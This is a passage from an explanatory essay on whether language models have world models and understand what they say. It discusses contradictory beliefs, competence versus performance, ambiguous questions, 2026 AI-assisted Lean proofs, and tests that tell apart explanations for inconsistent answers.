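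That reply limits the comparison with people, but it also weakens the skeptic's argument. If we can't infer understanding from a model's right answers as we would from a person's, we also can't so easily infer a lack of understanding from its wrong ones.

People can hold contradictory beliefs for a long time. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he used to believe three things that couldn't all be true: that Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs were in fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. Lewis understood streets and compass directions, so understanding doesn't require all of a person's beliefs to be consistent.

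Skeptics answer that Lewis noticed the conflict and corrected it for good, while a chatbot that acknowledges a contradiction will start the next conversation with the same parameters and may repeat it. This difference is real, and it is why Marcus insists that a world model must be updatable. But it shows that chatbots don't learn from their conversations, not that they have no picture of the world.

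### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker says. A tired or distracted speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Likewise, a chatbot could have learned a fact but fail to produce it because it had to choose its first word too early, or because the question reversed the order in which it learned the fact.

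One objection is that a defender can explain away any failure by claiming that the model has hidden competence. To avoid this, researchers need to name in advance the obstacle they think is hiding the competence, remove it without supplying the answer, and check whether the model improves. Some of the results above meet this standard. Reasoning helped GPT-5 recall Wikipedia facts, and describing the task first helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the car wash question, and neither step supplied the answer.

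A skeptic can still object that the extra steps may create understanding that wasn't there before. That is hard to rule out for the car wash question, because the model has to put several facts together. It is much less likely for an isolated fact, such as where a band first played, because the model can't work it out from general principles.

The distinction also applies to good performance, so consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Someone can recite a definition without being able to use it, and a model can repeat a correct answer but fail to answer related questions coherently, which Xu and colleagues call "brittle belief". A stable answer can also be wrong, like GPT-5's about the seahorse emoji.

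### Whether it was the same question

The argument also assumes that the model answered the question the user meant to ask. If it didn't, as with GPT-4.1 and Obama's presidency, two answers that seem to contradict each other may answer different questions.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) suggests a way to spot ambiguity. Five models each wrote programs to represent the same games and everyday situations. Only 28 of the 134 working game programs had exactly the same structure as the reference version, and agreement varied more between games than between models. The paper concludes that when all five models differ from the reference on the same game, it is probably because the game has several reasonable interpretations. But models with similar training can also share a mistake, so it helps to ask people as well.

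Choosing the ordinary reading of a question is part of understanding it, but it is a different ability from knowing who was president. A historian who misunderstands a tourist's question still knows the history. Misreading doesn't explain every wrong answer, though, because nobody has suggested a sensible reading of "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" under which the right answer is someone other than Tom Cruise.

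### The mathematical proofs of 2026

In his 2025 essay, Marcus claimed that language models do everything "through mimicry". On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof followed half a year of other major AI results, including OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem in September and its release of 706 results at once in October.

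The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Experts certified that the proof is correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the proof would run to about 60,000 pages in ordinary prose, after Alpöge admitted that his earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke.

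A model can't produce a new proof of that length by copying text, because the steps have to fit together. This makes it very hard to maintain that Claude only imitates what people have written, at least in mathematics. But it doesn't show that Claude is consistent. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. It would complete 1,000 steps without an error only about 0.004% of the time. If a checker rejects every wrong step and the model gets five tries at each, the model will almost always succeed. The finished proof will contain no contradictions, even if the model produced many while working on it.

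Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed how much it owed to Alpöge's guidance and to Lean. It also drew on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people built over years. He doubts that the method will work in fields where a computer can't check the answers. When OpenAI released its results in October, Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, wrote that the system could be a step toward general intelligence, or might not generalize at all beyond fields where a computer can check the answers.

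Lean checks mathematical proofs automatically and requires every definition to be spelled out. No program rejects an everyday answer such as "2027 is not next year" before the user sees it, and a question about the car wash leaves the reader to work out what the trip is for. Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. The Lean proofs can't settle this, because they don't test whether the same model answers questions about ordinary facts consistently without a checker.

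### Four explanations and their predictions

"Chatbots don't understand" could mean several things, which researchers can test separately. A model might have no world model of a subject, or it might have one that it uses for only some questions. It might have several unconnected ones, like contradictory pages in Batson's book. Or it might have a sound world model but misinterpret the user's question.

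| Explanation | If you reword the question | If you state the intended reading | If you change the fact inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | Answers follow the wording, with no common picture behind them | No reliable improvement | There is no shared fact to change |
| One world model, partly reached | Some wordings bring out the right answer | Helps only if it also prompts recall | Related answers change together |
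| Several unconnected ones | Each kind of question has its own steady answer | The conflict remains | Some answers change and others don't |
| A sound one, but a misread question | Answers are right for one reading or another | The answer is corrected at once | Related answers change together |

Changing an internal map changed the answers in Othello-GPT and the fruit grids, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models have no world model at all. A model could still lack one for a particular subject, such as chess in the version of ChatGPT that Marcus tested. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, have parts of a world model, but that these are scattered across prompts, parameters and other software, which makes them hard to inspect or update.

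When one extra sentence in the prompt corrects a wrong answer, the model may have failed to recall a fact or may have misread the question. The content of that sentence helps distinguish the two. Naming December 2020 clarifies the question for GPT-4.1. An instruction to think first adds nothing about the year, so if it alone corrects the answer, a failure to recall or use a fact becomes a more likely explanation. This test is imperfect, because a model may also notice a better reading of the question while it thinks.

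Rewording a question can't easily show whether a model has one world model that it uses for only some questions or several unconnected ones, because either could produce right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others. Changing the language model itself is more informative. When researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, its answer about the state capital changed from Austin to Sacramento, which suggests a representation that more than one question can use. But when the Stanford researchers tried to change the year a model treated as current, they couldn't get the year it stated and the tenses it used to change together. These results come from different models, but a single model could have a shared representation of geography and separate ones for the date.
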